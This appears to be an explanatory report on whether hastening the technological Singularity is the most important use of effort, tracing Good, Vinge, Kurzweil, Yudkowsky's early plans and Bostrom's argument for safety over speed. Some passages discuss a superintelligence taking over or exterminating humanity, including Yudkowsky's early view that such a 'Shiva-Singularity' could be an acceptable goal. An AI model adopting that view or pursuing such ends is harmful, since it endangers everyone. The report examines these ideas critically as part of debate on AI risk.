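# Is Hastening the Technological Singularity the Most Important Use of Effort?

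## What the Singularity is, and what it means to make it a priority

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, together with the rapid change that proponents expect to follow. Nobody has brought it about, and people disagree over whether anyone can. Since the 1990s, some transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, have argued that making it happen as soon as possible does more good than any other project. They reason that a mind far smarter than any human would be more likely than people are to solve problems such as disease and war, so building one first may be the quickest way to solve them. Others answer that such a mind could kill everyone, that its makers should take their time, or that the project draws effort away from better ones.

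### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument behind the Singularity is older than the term. I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with an ordinary person's intellect, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

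*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) draws a practical conclusion from this in its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This is an early claim that speed should be a priority. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces Good's urgency to the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which Good thought only better thinking could overcome. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often leave out. In a 1998 biographical note, which a friend passed to Barrat, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international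 competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines' takeover.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later paper from the research group Forethought, divides Good's loop into three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first. The software loop also has the shortest delays, because each round waits only for a new model to be trained, while the chip production loop has to wait for new factories. The speed of an explosion would therefore depend partly on whether better software alone can sustain it.

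The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. He argued that past that point our old models of the future would stop working, much as an animal's model of the world would not have predicted human history.

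The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word more broadly. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. He bases this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expects the growth to stay finite, though it will seem like a break in history to people without enhanced minds.

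Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings around 2000 shaped the doctrine of the movement for a fast Singularity, distinguished these usages in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims, which support each other, are that change accelerates, that smarter minds would make a stranger future, and that smarter minds could make minds smarter still. The strong claims conflict: Kurzweil's is that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when milestones will arrive, Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything a superhuman mind would do, and Good's is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, like a nuclear chain reaction. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good.

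The priority claim requires Vinge's event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. It also requires enough of Good's feedback, in which machines design better machines, for the new mind to do what people cannot. This intelligence explosion could be slow. A fast one would bring the benefits sooner but leave less time to correct a mistake. The claim cannot rest on the strong form of Kurzweil's view, because if technological trends fix the date, one more researcher hardly moves it. Nor can it rest on the strong form of Vinge's, since nobody can say that a wholly unpredictable world would be a good one.

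The word "singularitarian" has also shifted in meaning. Kurzweil applies it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which doesn't commit them to any project. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records that Yudkowsky uses it for an activist who sets out to create a Singularity for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Only singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense have to defend a claim about priorities.

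As of December 2026, machines do part of the work of designing machines. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026). Hastening the Singularity now means adding to the work of a large industry.

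### Five claims in one

"Hastening the Singularity is the most important use of effort" joins five claims:

1. The Singularity can happen.
2. It would be good.
3. Effort can bring it forward.
4. Earlier is better than later.
5. No other use of the same effort does more.

All five claims have to be true, so the whole argument is much less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

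The philosopher David Chalmers has made the most careful case that the Singularity is possible, and LessWrong's *Singularity* summarises it. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, so engineers might too, or they might copy a working brain in software. If they can extend the method they used, it leads to intelligence above the human level, and the same reasoning then applies again. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not happen. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the computer hardware of the time fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and later hardware might never catch up.

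Vinge was much less sure that the result would be good. He could imagine a golden age in which people live as long as the universe allows, but also human extinction. He held that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that any country forbidding it merely hands that advantage to someone else. If so, prevention is hopeless, but the argument also suggests that deliberate efforts to hasten the Singularity are unnecessary, since competition will drive it anyway. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right way to do so may be hard to identify.

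### Expected value and the next hour of work

Nobody knows how any of this will turn out, so the people who argue about it weigh each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Expected value*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people. Its expected value is ten lives, the same as an effort with a 20% chance of saving 50.

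Under this rule, a large enough gain or loss can outweigh everything else on the list even when it is improbable. 80,000 Hours describes a bet uncomfortably similar to the subject of this report. Someone who takes it has a 51% chance of making the world's future twice as valuable, but otherwise the world ends. Since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, the bet's expected value is two per cent higher than that of leaving the world alone. The organisation would still refuse it, and points out that anyone who kept accepting it would almost certainly end the world. It counts such cases among the unsolved problems of decision theory, because the known alternatives to expected value have paradoxes of their own. An argument for hastening the Singularity faces the same problem if it rests on a slightly higher expected value and accepts a risk of extinction.

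The value of a goal also differs from the value of one more hour spent on it. *EA Concept*, a primer from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of doing the most good, illustrates this with water and diamonds. People need water to live, but where it is plentiful, another gallon is worth far less than another diamond. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of 1,000 people who have each added ten units of value to a cause. If returns diminish, as they normally do, the next person will add fewer than ten. Similarly, superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, could be the most valuable thing anyone ever makes, but an extra hour spent hastening it could still be worth little if the engineers already working on it would finish at nearly the same time anyway.

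### Whose wellbeing counts

How good an early Singularity would be also depends on whose wellbeing we count. On the total view, the best outcome has the most total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives this total as the number of people times their average wellbeing, N × Q. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both total 1,000, so they are equally good. On person-affecting views, we instead judge outcomes by how they affect people who exist anyway, and the happiness that additional people would have is no reason to add them. *Population axiology*, by Hilary Greaves, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for this idea, "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

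If humanity survives, future people could outnumber the living many times over. On the total view, the loss from an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) includes all of their lives as well as the present ones. A person-affecting view leaves out most of those future people, so it gives far more weight to people alive today who will die of age or disease before a late Singularity arrives.

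Philosophers have not settled the matter. The total view implies that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better world with a vastly larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. Most people find that hard to accept. The neutrality in Narveson's slogan has problems too. Greaves reports proofs that no theory of this kind can satisfy every requirement that seems compelling at first, and concludes that choosing a theory means deciding which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. An argument for speed that works on only one of these views therefore depends on that view being right.

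### Sooner, or better

Hastening the Singularity changes when it happens. Making it safer changes how it goes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, worked out how differently the two behave. Suppose that progress of every kind moves forward by a short time δt, that humanity now produces value at the rate v₀ per year, and that it will produce value at the rate v₁ in its final year. If some outside event fixes the date of humanity's end, such as the death of the sun, then people skip a stretch of life at today's level and gain an equal stretch at the final level:

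gain ≈ (v₁ − v₀) × δt

If humanity's own progress causes the end, for instance through a lethal invention, then the end moves forward as well. People lose the stretch at today's level and get nothing in exchange:

gain ≈ −v₀ × δt

Someone unsure whether the end date is fixed can combine the two cases. If p is the chance that it is fixed, moving everything forward has positive expected value when p × v₁ is greater than v₀. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, as Ord supposes for illustration in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, any chance above 10% is enough. This is a low threshold, and Ord thinks the argument is a promising way to rescue the case for progress. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely.

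The length of the future appears in neither formula. A year's advance is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, except that a longer history may reach a higher level of value. In contrast, the value of lowering the risk of extinction grows with the amount that would otherwise be lost. Nick Bostrom had already used this contrast in a 2003 paper. Ord also warns about inventions that would come anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably gained their descendants little more than time. Several companies are now trying to build superintelligence, so anyone who helps one of them get there sooner may also gain little more than time.

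Ord's formulas, though, describe all progress moving together, whereas hastening AI moves one technology ahead of the rest. An earlier Singularity is more dangerous if laws and safety research do not keep pace, but the future could be safer overall if AI protects against other dangers. Either way, changing the date also changes the risk, so the simple formulas are not enough to settle the question.

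### The main positions

- **Speed first:** the Singularity would do so much good, and delay costs so many lives, that people should bring it about as soon as they can.
- **Safety first:** the chance that it goes well matters far more than the date, so effort should go into alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct accord with what its makers or humanity intend.
- **Wait:** nobody should create superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, even if that takes decades.
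- **Spend the effort elsewhere:** superintelligence is too doubtful, too distant or already too well funded, and the same work would do more good on other problems.

People combine these positions. Someone can want alignment research to go as fast as possible and also want people to stop building more powerful AI. Many who put safety first still expect the Singularity, if it goes well, to be the best thing that ever happens.

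## The Singularitarian case for speed

The speed-first position took shape in the early writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. At seventeen, he announced his first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a post to the mailing list of a transhumanist group called the Extropians. The post gave the essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By 2001 he had added a set of principles, a plan with dates and costs, and a nonprofit organisation to carry it out. He later changed his mind, and in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* he describes his years as an accelerationist as a time before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". The early texts are still worth examining because they show what a person has to believe to put speed first.

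### A mind that solves the other problems

Yudkowsky kept revising "Staring into the Singularity". A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than 2000, so his mailing-list posts are the better guide to what he thought in 1996. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opened with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs running on those computers do the research? Suppose that these researchers think as fast as their hardware runs. Once AI reaches the human level, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

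2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, computing speed grows without limit within four years. This is Good's loop applied to speed, and it works only if the speed of thought is the only limit on research. If each round also needs three months of experiments or factory work, no doubling can take less than three months, so computing speed still grows very fast but remains finite at any date.

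Yudkowsky wanted to show that the new mind would understand things people cannot, not just think faster. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted his own definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagined a mind one step above ours, which would find everything people can invent obvious, and everything they can comprehend obvious in retrospect. It would take in all human knowledge at once, the way people take in a picture.

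The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, made the practical case in its essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The Institute granted that nobody can set an upper limit on what superintelligence could do, but thought that people can set lower limits. If they can see how more or faster human thinking would solve a problem, a smarter mind can probably solve it too, perhaps in a different way. Suppose that ten thousand extra biologists could cure Alzheimer's disease in a century. A mind that did the same thinking in a month should cure it much sooner, though perhaps not in a month, because part of that century would be spent waiting for patients to age.

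The argument also needs the mind to want to help, not just to be able to. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, an exchange with a reader named Tim Freeman, said he was more certain that such minds, which he called "Powers", would be ethical than that the sun would rise. In the post on Singularity-worship, he argued that people pursue one goal for the sake of another, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue and wants the tissue to stop an itch. These chains end in wants that evolution or upbringing supplied, and nothing justifies those wants, so a mind that questions all its goals will look for one that justifies itself. Yudkowsky thought that such a goal, if there is one, would be the same for everybody, just as a first cause of the universe would be the same for every observer. He called it the Meaning of Life. Since he couldn't find it, he adopted the interim goal of creating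 a mind that could, and he expected a Power to reason in the same way.

But there may be no goal that justifies itself, and even if there is, a mind could understand it perfectly well and keep pursuing the goals its makers built into it. Yudkowsky partly recognized this, because he made his conclusion depend on whether the Meaning could override built-in goals. In the 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) still thought that a superintelligent mind would probably be highly ethical, but no longer claimed to know that its ethics would look like kindness to people. By then he was working on "Friendly AI", his term for AI deliberately designed to be benevolent.

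Even if the reasoning about goals succeeds, it supports creating a greater mind but not hurrying to do so. People have always lived without knowing the meaning of life, and could do so for another fifty years. To justify speed, one would have to show that delay makes something worse.

### 150,000 deaths a day

The case for speed rests partly on the death toll. Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors "live lives of quiet desperation". He hoped to end all of this, including old age, poverty, cruelty and tyranny, though he added that this could never be a promise. At his figure, about 55 million people die each year and more than 6,000 each hour. In 1996 he guessed that the Singularity would come one or two years sooner if Bill Gates took up the cause. If that guess was right and the Singularity ends death, persuading Gates would have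 saved between 55 and 110 million lives.

The calculation assumes that the Singularity would end most deaths soon after it arrived, that everyone would share in the benefit, and that hurrying would not make it more likely to go wrong. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and roughly 0.9% of them died that year. If reaching the Singularity a year sooner added more than 0.9 percentage points to the chance that it would kill everyone, hurrying would have caused more deaths on average than it prevented, even without counting people not yet born.

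Freeman had made a related objection in 1996. He thought the aim should be to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity, since the suffering in the meantime is small compared with what people would lose if it never came. He saw a good chance that it would not happen by 2035 and advised people to look after their health so they could wait for it. Yudkowsky answered that the quickest path was also the most likely to succeed. He wrote that if the Singularity didn't happen by 2035, it wouldn't happen at all, because "the problem at this point isn't lack of technology, it's lack of time".

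The two men wanted the same thing but disagreed about whether the world would last long enough for anyone to be careful. Freeman also passed on a remark by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, that the sooner people start work on it, the more primitive the surrounding technology will be, and the more time they will have between first noticing the danger and facing it. An early start might therefore be safer because it leads to a slower arrival. Yudkowsky dismissed this too, and suggested that the Singularity might come fourteen hours after he walked into a nanotechnology laboratory.

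### The race against nanotechnology

Nanotechnology was also the reason Yudkowsky thought time was short. Drexler used the word to mean machines that build things atom by atom, which could in principle include weapons and copies of themselves. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence", Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles. He argued that people could choose only which came first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

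In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected a nanotechnological war. He thought powerful organisations would develop the weapons as fast as they could and immediately use them for blackmail or attack, while others tried to steal the technology or seize power. He also thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them. He expected the war to kill most of the Earth's population and saw a significant chance that it would kill everyone. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture how events would unfold, and that he could find no account of the stages through which the technology would pass. His account therefore gives little support for the word "inevitably", which he used of the war in the Principles.

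To judge how urgent the race was, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first and made it easier to develop. Drexler had suggested 2015 for nanotechnology in a 1995 magazine article. Yudkowsky first gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the 2012 date to 2010 or earlier.

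| Technology | Date at the current rate | Years behind nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | 0 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Devices joining brain and computer | 2020 | 10 |
| Contributions from people enhanced as children | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading (copying a mind into a computer) | 2040 | 30 |

AI therefore had to arrive about ten years early. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target and said 2005, the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge, would be better. Uploading had thirty years to make up and was harder to accelerate, so he thought it would almost certainly come too late. Re-engineered adults were due sooner than AI, but he thought money would speed up AI more easily. He stressed that 2010 was a deadline, not a forecast. Nanotechnology might be slow to arrive, but nobody could count on having until 2020.

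Anyone in such a race could also try to slow the rival down. Yudkowsky refused to, for four reasons he gave in the Principles. First, a ban in the Western democracies would leave nanotechnology to rogue states and terrorists. Second, some technologists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, so each camp would sabotage the other and leave the future to less far-sighted people. Third, politicians who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI. Fourth, he did not trust himself or anyone else to know which technologies to suppress, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He objected only to suppressing the development of dangerous technologies, and favoured stopping them from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons.

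He rejected delaying the Singularity for similar reasons. He argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, someone would build a greater mind despite any safeguards, so a delay would only leave a later generation with the same options. During the delay, people then living would die of old age, including all four of his grandparents. The coercion needed for a long delay would also push the work into secret laboratories.

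Those costs are real, but delay could still be useful even if the options stay the same. A patient who postpones an operation for a year still chooses between surgery and no surgery, but the surgeon may be much better by then. Likewise, a later generation might have a far better chance of building a superintelligence that does what people want. Yudkowsky's own decision method, explained in the Plan, compares actions by how they change the probabilities of different futures. By that standard, delay is useless only if the odds of a good outcome don't improve.

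### A plan and $100,000

The Plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become smarter, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky believed that this would take more brilliant programming than any one project could afford. He proposed that volunteers develop the core of the system in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. It would first be used as a programmer's assistant that found bugs and cut the cost of writing software. Companies would then build an industry around it, with many more people and computers improving it than the Singularitarians could ever pay for.

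Yudkowsky needed about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 to be sure the project would last three years. This would pay for one programmer to write a new programming language called Flare and for Yudkowsky himself to start programming the AI. With $30,000 they could launch the project and hope for grants, and with no money part-time volunteers could start slowly. He didn't think two programmers would bring about the Singularity, but he wanted a solid organisation that could grow once larger donors appeared.

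That organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in mid-2000 with the support of the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Wikipedia (2011) gives its purpose as working towards a self-improving Friendly AI. The strategy changed almost at once. In a note added to the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make the new industry unnecessary, and that the Institute now meant to have a private team design the AI in three stages. The aim changed later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states that the Institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

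### What had to wait

On politics, Yudkowsky adopted what he called Clemmensen's Law, which he quoted from another writer. It holds that the existing system is good enough to carry technology to the Singularity, that moderate reforms will hardly change the date, and that radical ones will probably delay it, because the upheaval takes time even if the new system is better. Yudkowsky's own version was "Don't meddle." He warned Singularitarians not to let enthusiasm or indignation draw them into the problems of sociology and politics.

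The rule compares reforms only by their effect on the date of the Singularity. A reform that saved a million lives in the meantime but left the date unchanged would count for nothing, even though the daily death toll was one of his reasons for wanting speed. He could reply that the same effort would save more lives if it went into AI, but he would then have to show how many days an hour of work on AI gains. Neither the Principles nor the main argument of the Plan attempts this.

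Yudkowsky wanted to hasten uses of AI that would help society cope with change, such as education, but not those that would raise productivity so quickly that they caused mass unemployment. He counted only an event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System as complete failure, while a war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

The same ranking shapes his fallback plan of building survival stations in space in case nanotechnology came first. The stations would have to sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a viable culture, be ready before the weapons were, and lie outside the line of fire. He put saving the species ahead of saving individuals, himself included, because if intelligence survived anywhere in the Solar System, someone would eventually build an AI. He thought it would be even better to design a cruder seed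 AI in advance that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He expected a nuclear war to set humanity back ten to fifty years without ending it, and suggested preparing for one by storing knowledge of AI and computing somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia.

These fallbacks weaken the case for hurrying. If a colony in space would be enough to bring about a Singularity eventually, then anyone who cares mainly about whether it ever happens can work on survival without rushing AI. Only someone who also cares about when it happens, because people are dying in the meantime, still has a reason to hurry.

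### The decision example

The method behind all these rankings is expected value, which Yudkowsky applied to possible futures in an appendix to the Plan. His example compares two actions:

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Action 1 makes a Singularity more likely, but also makes war more likely. Yudkowsky did not assign values to the three futures, and the answer depends on them. Suppose that the Singularity counts as +1, nanowar as −1 and everything else as 0. Then action 2 is better:

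Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

If nanowar instead counts as 0, no worse than things going on as they are, action 1 wins by 0.50 to 0.45. The answer changes at −0.5, where nanowar is half as bad as the Singularity is good and both actions score 0.35.

The futures in the last column matter as well. A world that has had neither a nanowar nor a Singularity can still have one later, and Yudkowsky thought that it must. Life as we know it, he wrote, ends either when people blow themselves up or when they invent better minds. So let r be the chance that a world in the last column eventually reaches the Singularity. If all that matters is whether the Singularity ever happens, as Freeman proposed, the actions score:

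Action 1: 0.50 + 0.20r

Action 2: 0.45 + 0.35r

Action 2 is better whenever r is greater than one third. People who expect the world to destroy itself soon will put r below one third and choose action 1, while those who think humanity would probably survive will choose action 2, accepting a smaller chance of an early Singularity to get a larger chance of one happening at all.

The method, then, does not by itself favour haste. Yudkowsky favoured haste because he forecast that the world, left alone, would end in a nanotechnological war. He never did the arithmetic for real decisions, and thought it was enough to estimate quantities to within a factor of ten. He wrote that people should not use the method at all if small changes in the assumptions altered the advice. The scores in his own example differ by only five percentage points, so it fails that test.

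He did draw one practical rule from the method. Some people preferred a Singularity through uploading because they thought a mind that began as a human would be kinder than one that began as a program. He wrote that even if they were right, they shouldn't sabotage AI research, because fighting among Singularitarians would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and a nanowar more likely. The rule is sensible if a nanowar is close. If it isn't, delay does less harm, and getting a kind superintelligence rather than an unkind one may justify a long delay.

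### A Singularity that kills everyone

Yudkowsky went further than most later advocates of speed would. In the Principles, he imagined that people knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. He wrote that even this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, might be a goal that all humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He found it much less attractive than "Apotheosis", his name for a future of endless growth for every human being, and offered it as the best choice if nothing better was possible.

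The claim fits two of his other views. In 1996 he had written that if human lives have no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He also held that Singularitarians must be willing to share everyone else's fate. This rule excluded anyone who hoped to become a god and leave the others behind, but it allowed someone who believed the Singularity would wipe out humanity, as long as they expected to die too.

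Whether such an extinction would be bad depends on one's view of extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes three kinds of view. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for instance because people suffer or die early. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what humanity would miss by not continuing to exist. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

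Yudkowsky's comparison faces problems on the first two. Deaths from old age are spread over time, and people who die of old age leave behind children, friends and others who can continue their work. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the young along with the old and leave nobody to carry on. On a further-loss view, the new mind might make up for some of this if its own existence were valuable enough. Yudkowsky supposed that it would be "something better" because he argued that every sufficiently intelligent mind finds the same self-justifying goal. If that argument fails, a mind that destroys humanity may put nothing of value in its place. Even if everyone could share the goal, it would not follow that a few programmers may choose it for them.

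### After the deadline

By the end of 2010 there had been neither a nanotechnological war nor a superintelligence. In 1996 Yudkowsky had thought that he and the right people could probably raise the money and reach the Singularity within five years. By 2004 the Singularity Institute promised only that people would be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence in "the next few years or decades", in an introductory text reproduced in Nova's *The Singularity Institute* (2004). The nanotechnology forecast turned out to be worse. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might build molecular robots a century from now, but thought even this less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

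AI also missed Yudkowsky's date of 2020, but by much less. By 2026 AI was doing part of the work of designing its successors, while nobody had built Drexler's machines. AI came first, contrary to what he had feared, and without a movement to arrange it. He was right that AI would grow fastest once an industry formed around it, and that helping programmers would be one of its first profitable uses. But he was wrong about how people would build it. He insisted that AI was not a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, yet today's leading systems are built with fairly general training methods, enormous amounts of data and a great deal of hardware. The industry therefore solved a different problem from the one that two programmers with $100,000 were working on.

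Without nanotechnology, the choice between a superweapon and a superintelligence no longer has a date. Another weapon, such as an engineered plague, could replace it, but an advocate of speed would have to show that the new danger is large, that it is coming soon, and that a superintelligence would reduce it by more than the danger it added. Yudkowsky derived the ten years he wanted to gain directly from his two dates. Without a date for the danger, it is impossible to tell whether the world needs AI ten years sooner, one year sooner, or no sooner.

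The argument that speed would save lives never depended on nanotechnology. People still die every day of causes that a superintelligence might remove, so the argument is as strong now as it was in 2000, and it still depends on the assumption that hurrying adds little danger. The hope that a superintelligence would solve humanity's other problems also remains, but it is just as good a reason to build one slowly.

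The argument against suppression also survives, and it applies more directly to AI than it did to nanotechnology, now that AI is the technology people want to restrict. If it is correct, bans will fail or drive the work into worse hands. That is a reason for governments not to ban AI, but it gives programmers and donors no reason to help AI arrive sooner, because someone who thinks AI can't be stopped can still work only on making it safe.

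## Why concern for all future people favours safety over speed

Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day is fewer than two per second. On the total view, which counts everyone who could come to exist, a second of delay means losing far more lives than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the loss at ten trillion lives or more per second, but argued that anyone who cares about those lives should put safety ahead of speed.

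### Ten trillion lives per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars that are shining on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people, so the energy goes to waste until such a civilisation arrives. To work out how many lives this costs, he considers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and makes three estimates:

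- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Each star could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second, if people learn to build planet-sized structures with nanotechnology.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

Bostrom assumes that a computer simulating a person's brain and surroundings would give rise to experiences like ours. The number of people who could live at the same time is then

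10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each person lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Some readers will doubt that computers can have experiences, so he repeats the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. If ten billion of them can live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³, and each second of delay means the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the world's present population. Both figures are meant to be cautious. In an earlier paper, Milan Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ or more lives per century, but he assumed that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to allowing.

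These numbers seem to make an overwhelming case for haste. If someone's work leads people to settle the supercluster one second sooner, at least ten trillion additional people will live. Bostrom remarks that few other charitable causes could compete with this. He assumes that these lives would be worth living, which a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably ensure. The argument works on any view that adds up what is good in different people's lives and gives it the same weight whenever it happens. That includes utilitarianism, but also views that value friendship, achievement or character as well as happiness.

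### From haste to safety

The calculation compares settling the stars early with settling them late. It leaves out the possibility that people never settle them at all.

Suppose that the future, once it gets going, has a steady value of v per year and lasts until a fixed date T years from now. Its total value is v × T. A delay of d years loses v × d, which is a share d/T of the total. Lowering existential risk by x raises the expected value by x × v × T. The two are equal when

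x × v × T = v × d, so d = x × T

This derivation gives Bostrom's result, although he does not write out the steps. If the future lasts a billion years, roughly the time Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. The delays that people can cause or prevent last years or decades.

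The number of people cancels out of the equation because v appears on both sides. The result is the same whether a second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives, 10¹³ lives or one. On the total view, speed and safety both matter a great deal because the numbers are so large, but which matters more depends only on how long the delay is compared with the future.

The assumption of steady value makes some difference. If people spread through space at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. If value grows in the same way until a fixed end, a delay loses four times as large a share of it, and a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival makes up for a delay of 2.5 million years. The risk of extinction has a small effect in the other direction. A delay loses nothing if humanity dies out before the good years begin, so if the chance of survival is 80%, raising it to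 81% makes up for a delay of about 12 million years, not ten million. Neither change affects the conclusion.

Ord thinks that bringing all progress forward by a year might take a year's effort from everyone alive, so even people with unusually good opportunities should expect to bring it forward by only days. One day is one part in 365 billion of a billion-year future. If bringing the Singularity forward by a day adds more than a 1-in-365-billion chance of an existential catastrophe, it does more harm than good.

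Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He defines safety as the probability that people eventually settle the stars, so his argument allows a very long delay but treats a permanent ban on the necessary technology as a catastrophe. He reaches a different conclusion for people with a person-affecting view, because on that view people alive today also need to survive until the benefits arrive.

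The paper's name has since caused confusion. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that the term properly means the loss from delay, but many authors use it for the loss from extinction. The loss from delay, taken alone, is a reason to hurry, while the loss from extinction is a reason to be careful.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

Delay also causes a loss that the derivation leaves out. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving beyond the reach of anything we could send. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the part that people can still influence. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), something that left today at the speed of light could reach places up to about 16.6 billion light-years away. The paper treats this distance as a budget, and anything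 that takes time uses up some of it.

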